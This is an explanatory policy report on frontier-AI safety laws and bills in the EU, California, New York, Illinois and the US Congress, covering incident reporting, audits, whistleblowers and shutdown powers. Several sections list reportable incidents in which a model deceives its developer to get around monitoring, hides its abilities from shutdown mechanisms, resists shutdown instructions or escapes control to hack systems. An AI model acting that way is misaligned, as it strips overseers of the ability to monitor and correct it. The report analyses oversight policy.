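By December 2026, four laws placed safety duties on labs: the EU's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. They rely on different combinations of published safety frameworks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent audits. In September 2026, California also passed two bills that regulate the auditors rather than the labs.

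| Law | Models or companies with the main duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Independent audit | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | No annual audit, but the Commission can test models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
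| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, with frameworks from 2028 |

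All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, companies that place a new model of this kind on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Open-source developers are exempt from some of this.)

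Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or its number of users. The EU can therefore cover a powerful model that took little computation to train, which none of the three states can do.

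The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. They also agree to submit a first incident report within deadlines that range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Meta must still meet the Act's requirements, but has to show that it does so in another way.

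The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The House members who asked OpenAI for its logs in August 2026 had none of these powers.

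The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. But it covers breaches of the law, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule may not be protected.

These rules have little connection to a failure at any particular lab. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament backed binding duties for foundation models in June 2023, five months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

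The United Kingdom has no comparable law. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The government's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading labs, some of them before release. It has technical expertise that most legislatures lack, but it relies on the labs' agreement and has no power to insist on access.

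### SB 1047, the California bill that failed

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in August. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

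Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes the bill as imposing strict liability, which would have made developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. The version that reached the governor required developers to take reasonable care.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He also argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models because these models affect national security. Wiener replied that companies could not escape the bill by leaving California, since it covered any developer doing business there. He added that the bill mostly required testing that the labs had already promised to do.

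William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researchers who had spoken out earlier that year, answered Kwon the next day. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They did not think California could wait for Congress, which could still override the state's law by passing its own. Their letter ties SB 1047 to a governance failure more directly than anything in the later state laws. It is good evidence that insiders distrusted OpenAI's promises, but not that this bill's rules were the right ones.

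Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether a model was used in high-risk settings. His objection about size has become stronger as labs have learned to train capable models with less computation. But SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, has the same compute threshold as SB 1047.

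After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend an approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 enacted parts of their report, including its call for more transparency. Wiener also wrote the new bill, and the table shows how much he gave up in it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required |
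| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |

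For a training run that used $140 million of computing, SB 1047's maximum would have been $14 million.

### SB 53 and published safety frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including which capabilities they consider dangerous, what safeguards they apply, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they manage risks from models they use internally. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though they could comply by disclosing that none were.

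Under SB 53, a lab must follow the framework it has published. If it doesn't, it can be fined, though only the state's attorney general can bring the case. The lab may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It can change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce a lab's voluntary commitments, but only until the lab drops them.

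Holding labs to their own commitments by law gives them a reason to promise less, because it is much harder to show that a lab broke a commitment to "appropriate testing" than that it skipped a precise test. But if the law is meant to gather evidence for later rules, as Brookings suggests, even vague frameworks would be useful, because legislators could compare them with better ones and see what to require next. That is a reasonable defence of a first law, but it depends on the legislature returning to the subject.

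The small fine is another weakness. At $1 million, it is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company just large enough to be covered, and a much smaller share for the leading labs. A lab might pay it rather than delay an important release, although it would also have to defend itself in a public lawsuit brought by the state.

Labs must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries give the state some information about models the public has never seen, but the labs write the summaries themselves, and the law gives the office no power to inspect the models.

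### Incident reporting in California

Incident reporting lets a public authority respond to a danger and notice when several labs have the same problem. SB 53 requires it for four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
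- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Only the fourth kind of reportable incident clearly covers a near miss. For instance, if an intruder copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the lab would not have to report the theft under the first kind.

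Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law because they could reveal security weaknesses. The public will get only anonymised totals in an annual report, starting in January 2027. State officials may pass the full reports to the legislature but don't have to, so legislators may still depend on those officials to find out what happened at a lab.

### Whistleblower protection in California

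SB 53 bans contracts and policies that stop certain employees from reporting a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who could deal with it. The danger must be specific and substantial and result from a catastrophic risk. The lab also may not punish these employees for reporting it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The court can order the lab to stop the retaliation while the case continues and make it pay a successful employee's legal fees.

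Large labs must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Staff who use it get monthly updates on the investigation, and the lab's officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. The board would then have a source of information independent of the chief executive, something OpenAI's outside directors largely lacked in 2023.

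Companies worry that whistleblower laws make it easier to leak trade secrets. SB 53 addresses this by protecting only reports made to the authorities or inside the company. The signatories of the 2024 open letter had also asked for protection for staff who go public.

SB 53's own whistleblower protections also cover only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify. But California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report violations of law, and SB 53 has made it a violation for a large lab to depart from its own framework. An engineer who isn't a covered employee can now rely on the general law when reporting that the lab skipped a test promised in its framework.

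### What SB 53's record shows about its origins

In the findings attached to SB 53, the legislature acknowledges that the major labs already publish safety frameworks, but states that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". This amounts to a finding that self-governance falls short, though it doesn't name a lab or an incident. The findings also cite the academics' report and testimony from legislative hearings.

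SB 53 is also connected to the dispute over OpenAI's governance through one of its sponsors, Encode. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists Encode as a sponsor alongside Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety, had filed a court brief against OpenAI's plan to become an ordinary for-profit business. The brief shows that one sponsor was worried about OpenAI's governance, but not that the legislators who voted for SB 53 were.

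The whistleblower rules are the part of the law that most resembles a response to OpenAI's exit agreements. But they may owe more to Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which already had such rules before the agreements became public.

### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it.

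The June 2025 version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself determined to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. It also defined reportable incidents more broadly. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes that these could include a model acting without a user's request, or unauthorised access to its weights, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

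Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the law closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law has no ban on releasing dangerous models, and its fines are a tenth of the original ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that it also lacks the independent audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts.

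The text that replaced it, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still goes beyond California's law in a few ways. For example, a lab must describe "in detail" how it handles the subjects in its framework, whereas California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. That should make it slightly harder for a lab to comply by making vague promises.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The large labs fund the office, which can write rules and consider requiring more information from labs, for instance after an incident. The office can therefore adjust its rules as it learns, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions in that state's law.

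A large lab may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its main owners and the people officials can contact. Unlike a licensing authority, the office that receives the statement can't reject a lab for having unsafe models. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

New York requires labs to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California gives labs 15 days from when they discover the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the 15 days began.

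New York gives labs 72 hours to report an incident, but the form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The lab can correct its report later. Critics of short deadlines worry that a lab will have to report before it understands what happened, and Fisher Phillips called the same deadline in SB 1047 "aggressive". MultiState compares New York's timetable to the one companies already follow for cybersecurity breaches. An early report, even if it is incomplete, is more useful to the authorities than a thorough one that arrives after the danger has passed.

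New York's findings are weak evidence of what prompted its law, because they largely repeat California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) even repeats California's mention of "wildfire forecasting and prevention" in its list of AI's benefits. The finding that some labs disclose too little is also almost the same as California's, so it probably reflects the decision to copy SB 53 more than a separate investigation by New York. Nor can the amendments have been inspired by Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, which happened a month before Hochul signed them, because their text dates from January.

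### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois copied most of California's framework rules and New York's reporting deadline, and added annual independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

Without an audit, a state mostly relies on the lab or a whistleblower to learn whether the lab has followed its framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

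The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large lab to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety and must see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. The lab may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the lab has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules, explains any material departures and assesses the lab's internal controls.

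Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The lab makes the redactions itself, and can remove trade secrets and information that might endanger security. State officials also get a redacted copy, so the attorney general, who enforces the law, will see less than the auditor the lab hired.

That arrangement makes the auditor's independence especially important. The main objection to private audits is that companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois bars the lab and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the lab from making payment depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must disclose conflicts of interest. These rules remove the most obvious incentives, but the lab can still replace an auditor it finds too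 strict.

Another difficulty is that the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and few such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. The lack of standards is less of a problem than it could be, because the auditor has to judge whether the lab followed the rules, not whether its model is safe. But this narrow scope also means that a lab with a weak framework can pass its audit every year.

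SB 315 protects whistleblowers in much the same words as SB 53, but leaves out California's rules on legal fees, the burden of proof and court orders. It sets no fine for retaliation and gives individuals no right to sue. An employee who suffers retaliation would probably have to rely on Illinois's existing Whistleblower Act.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have set a de facto national standard, since labs will offer their most advanced models in all of them. That is convincing for the requirements the states share, such as the framework, because a lab has little reason to write a different framework for each state. The audits could also benefit people elsewhere, since anyone will be able to read the published reports. Both effects depend on Congress leaving state law in place.

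SB 315 has no legislative findings, and nothing in its text links it to an incident at a lab. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes Pritzker as wanting Illinois to be a "national leader in setting guardrails for responsible innovation and growth". Legislators had finished the text by the end of May, three months after Anthropic weakened its framework, but only the timing suggests a connection. The Hugging Face breach cannot have influenced the law, because Pritzker signed it three days before the attack began.

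### California's rules for AI auditors

Unlike Illinois, California has not made audits compulsory. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills meant to help companies that want an audit find trustworthy auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

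CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how much that bill changed in the legislature. In its first version, the attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

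A later version dropped this protection and proposed a state commission to write standards for auditors. The California State Assembly described two levels, one for compliance with existing law and a higher one for emerging best practice. The final law includes neither the protection nor the commission. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to consult working groups on standards and to act on the selection and regulation of the verification bodies. Once designated, these bodies must report annually to the agency and the legislature.

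The two laws address a weakness in SB 315, which requires audits before there is an established profession to perform them. But a California lab doesn't have to use the verification bodies, and it no longer gets legal protection if it does. Their main customers may be labs that already want to prove they are careful, rather than the labs that most need checking.

The legislature had been considering both bills since early 2025, so they did not begin as a response to METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, which came out two weeks before they became law. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, said the law carried out a main recommendation of the governor's AI panel. McNerney said California was taking the lead because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks of AI.

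## Remedies proposed in the US Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by 4 December 2026, but its members had proposed several. Some would protect whistleblowers or make labs report accidents. Others would send auditors or government testers into the labs, make labs pay for damage their agents cause, let an official switch off a model, or ban the most powerful systems. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

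### Whistleblower protection and incident reporting

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced the same bill in the House. Grassley had written to OpenAI about its exit agreements in August 2024, and he argued that too many people who work in AI feel unable to speak up.

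The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let foreigners steal AI technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. Staff could report a danger even if it broke no rule, as the signatories of the 2024 open letter had wanted. Reports could go to a manager, a regulator, the Justice Department or any member of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could sue if the department took more than 180 days to decide. An employee who won could get the job back with twice the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights.

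Under the bill, a lab would have to rewrite some contracts and occasionally defend a lawsuit, but it would not have to delay a product. The main risk for labs is that an employee could take confidential plans to a congressional office over a difference of opinion, since researchers disagree about what is dangerous. But the bill would protect employees only if they reasonably believed the danger was real, and it would not protect disclosures to the press. The risk seems acceptable, given how often Congress has had to rely on a lab's own account of events.

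Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed a policy framework rather than a bill. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require developers to report material safety and security incidents promptly. These include agents that escape their developer's control, models with dangerous hacking abilities, failures of important safeguards, and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Moran's separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Secretary.

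Reporting burdens labs less than the other remedies, though a report may lead to an investigation. The word "material" is the weak point, because a lab can keep an incident quiet by deciding that it wasn't material. A bill can largely solve this by listing events that always count as material.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has such a list and most of the other duties states have imposed. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* records its referral to the House commerce and science committees.

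The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, but they had not based it on that incident. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) traces it to a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill contains no findings about any lab. A developer's duties depend on its size, and each tier in this table also has the duties of the tiers above it.

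| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
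| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The spending test covers some companies that face lighter requirements under the state laws. A new lab with $20 million in annual revenue is far below California's $500 million threshold, but it would count as large under this bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years.

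Under the state laws, labs decide how demanding their safety frameworks are. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements. The bill also defines an incident more broadly than California's law does. A lab would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt.

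The licensed bodies would be independent verification organizations, like those in California's SB 813. Their job would be harder than an ordinary auditor's because they would have to judge whether a lab's safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally, as well as whether the lab follows its framework. They would report to the Under Secretary and the lab at the same time, at least every six months. The lab would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended changes, and the organization would then have a week to give its opinion of that response. The bill leaves the rules on when a lab must make the changes to be set by regulation.

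An organization could lose its licence if models it had approved proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless the lab had ignored its warning about the problem. That gives the organization a reason not to be lenient, even though the lab pays it. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the organization only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

The standard for these assessments is seriously flawed. It treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million, so the model would pass if it brought society $1 billion in benefits. Many people would still not accept that risk. There is also no established method for estimating the probability of an event that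 has never happened, which the calculation requires.

Another weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Labs have learned to train better models with less computation, so the threshold might need to be lower to keep covering the most capable models. Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

The largest labs would pay for a yearly audit and continuing assessments, and would have to give outsiders access to their records, systems and staff. Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million for each day they continue, so a month of non-compliance could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

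*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, published on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill creates the Under Secretary's post in its list of definitions and provides no general budget for the office. The fees it collects cover only the cost of registering labs. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. Congress could easily fix this by funding the office in its annual spending bills, as it does for most agencies. If it did not, the duty to submit to continuing assessment might never begin, because the deadline runs from the date the Under Secretary first licenses an organization able to do the work.

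### What the Commerce Secretary must find before suspending a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a lab's development, release or internal use of a model, but only after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This definition nearly matches the one in California's SB 53, but it adds help with cyber weapons to the causes listed in that law, such as a model evading control.

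The finding must be in writing and give the facts and main reasons behind it. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, before completing the finding. The lab would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if there was no time. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The lab would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order and then decide within 30 days of the request. If the lab asked on the tenth day, the Secretary might have only five days after the decision to make the full finding and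 issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

Lawyers will probably argue over the word "imminent", because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under a literal reading, a small but material risk that exists today is "present", even if any disaster is years away. A Secretary who wanted to punish a lab could exploit that reading, and courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. Congress would do better to require evidence that the harm itself might happen soon.

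The procedure would also restrain the government. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most powerful models after concluding that their safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents, and the models went offline. The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of every order within three days.

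A lab that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. That may not be enough to make the lab comply, because a model that earns $20 billion a year brings in about $55 million a day, so the lab could keep running it, pay the fine and still make money. The criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably matter more to the people making the decision.

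### State laws and Trahan's new version

In return for these duties, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets, but a court might decide that obligations already in force are not "new". California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the bill does not list that area and has no whistleblower rules of its own.

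Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules. States could then exceed the federal rules, whereas the original bill would make those rules close to a maximum in those three areas. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. At the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

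### Government testing

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the government to do the testing itself, and introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists only two cosponsors and shows the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

The Energy Department, whose laboratories already test nuclear weapons technology, would run the programme. An AI lab that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over the information the department asked for, which could include the model's weights. It could not release the model without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

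The programme is partly meant to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for overseeing AI, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki. Quiver Quantitative's summary of the bill says the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on its test results, within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Testing first makes sense for legislators who don't yet know which rules they want, although Congress would have to legislate twice.

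The sponsors wrote the bill before the incidents of 2026 but have used them to argue for it. In September they told congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the threat to computer systems and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

A lab would face delay and the risk that someone would steal the model's weights, its most valuable secret, from the government. The sponsors can answer that the department already guards nuclear secrets, and that its staff can use classified information that private evaluators can't see. Congress could reduce the risk of theft further by having officials test the model on the lab's own premises.

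Senator Mark Warner proposed the SAFE AI Act in July 2026 as part of a wider framework. The act would give a similar task to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. According to Crowell & Moring, the institute would lead a process to test and verify AI models, and the act would prohibit software designed to bypass the models' safety controls. That ban would need an exception for researchers, who use such software to find weaknesses before criminals do.

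### Liability for hacking by AI agents

A company may struggle to recover its losses if an AI agent breaks into its computers. The main federal hacking law lets victims sue, but it generally applies to intentional break-ins, and a lab can argue that it never meant its agent to leave the test environment. The victim could sue for negligence instead, but would have to prove that the lab was careless, mostly using records the lab holds.

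Crowell & Moring describe two bills that would give victims a right to sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, are behind the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan is behind the CLAIM Act. Both bills respond to the labs' loss of control over their agents in 2026.

Liability costs careless labs much more than careful ones, at least if courts can tell them apart. Congress also doesn't have to define a dangerous model, because liability depends on whether an agent did damage. But compensation comes only after the harm, and no lab could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Supporters can reply that the prospect of paying, and the resulting insurance premiums, would change a lab's behaviour beforehand. That is convincing for an ordinary breach with an identifiable victim, but a larger possible bill adds little deterrence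 against a disaster that would bankrupt the lab anyway.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the Commerce Department's improvised action against Anthropic. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot have shaped its wording, including the exception for structured testing.

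The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. At $2 per chip per hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations with the chips described earlier, slightly less than California's threshold. If the price fell by half, the threshold would double in terms of operations. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, so it could correct for this.

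Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), these companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off users and shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report an incident, which could be any of the following:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
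- a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that such an incident had happened, whereas the Commerce Secretary could act under the FRONTIER Act on evidence of a risk alone. A loss of control or an attempt to hide from monitoring would be enough for a Homeland Security order, even without a disaster. The response would have to be proportionate and could be as mild as suspending one account. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The order would have no expiry date, which is harder to justify than the FRONTIER Act's limits of 45 and 90 days.

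Most labs can already switch off models on their own servers, so maintaining that ability would cost them relatively little. An actual shutdown would cost a lab far more, and could also harm hospitals or power companies that depend on the model. Under the bill, the department must consider that danger and the use of backup systems. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

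Some opponents think the government already has enough power, as its action against Anthropic showed. Lieu replies that the episode proves his point, since officials had to use a trade rule that defined no risk thresholds and gave them no option between inaction and a complete shutdown. He is right about the lack of intermediate steps, but it is less clear that the country needs two emergency powers in two departments. If Congress passed both bills as written, the departments could end up arguing over who was in charge, because the FRONTIER Act describes its procedure as the only one for imminent catastrophic risks.

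### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers on 23 September 2026. The bill would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Labs would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

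The sponsors cite the labs' loss of control over their agents and their broken promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, states that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if they could not make it safe. Sanders and Casar argue that the companies did nothing meaningful to back this up.

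Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity.

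If officials tested a model in ten domains and it beat people in four and equaled them in six, it would probably fall under the earlier definition but not the later one. The result also depends on which people officials compare it with. A model might beat the average adult in nine of the ten, a typical professional in six and the best living expert in two. It would then count as superintelligent by the first two standards, but it would be legal if officials used the third. The choice of domains matters just as much, because AI systems can be excellent at mathematics and poor at simple physical tasks.

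The part about disempowering humanity is even harder to apply, since nobody can safely test whether a system could do it. Officials would have to infer that ability from other abilities, such as hacking and deception. The bill would therefore also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring also lists the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down, but as part of the definition of superintelligence.

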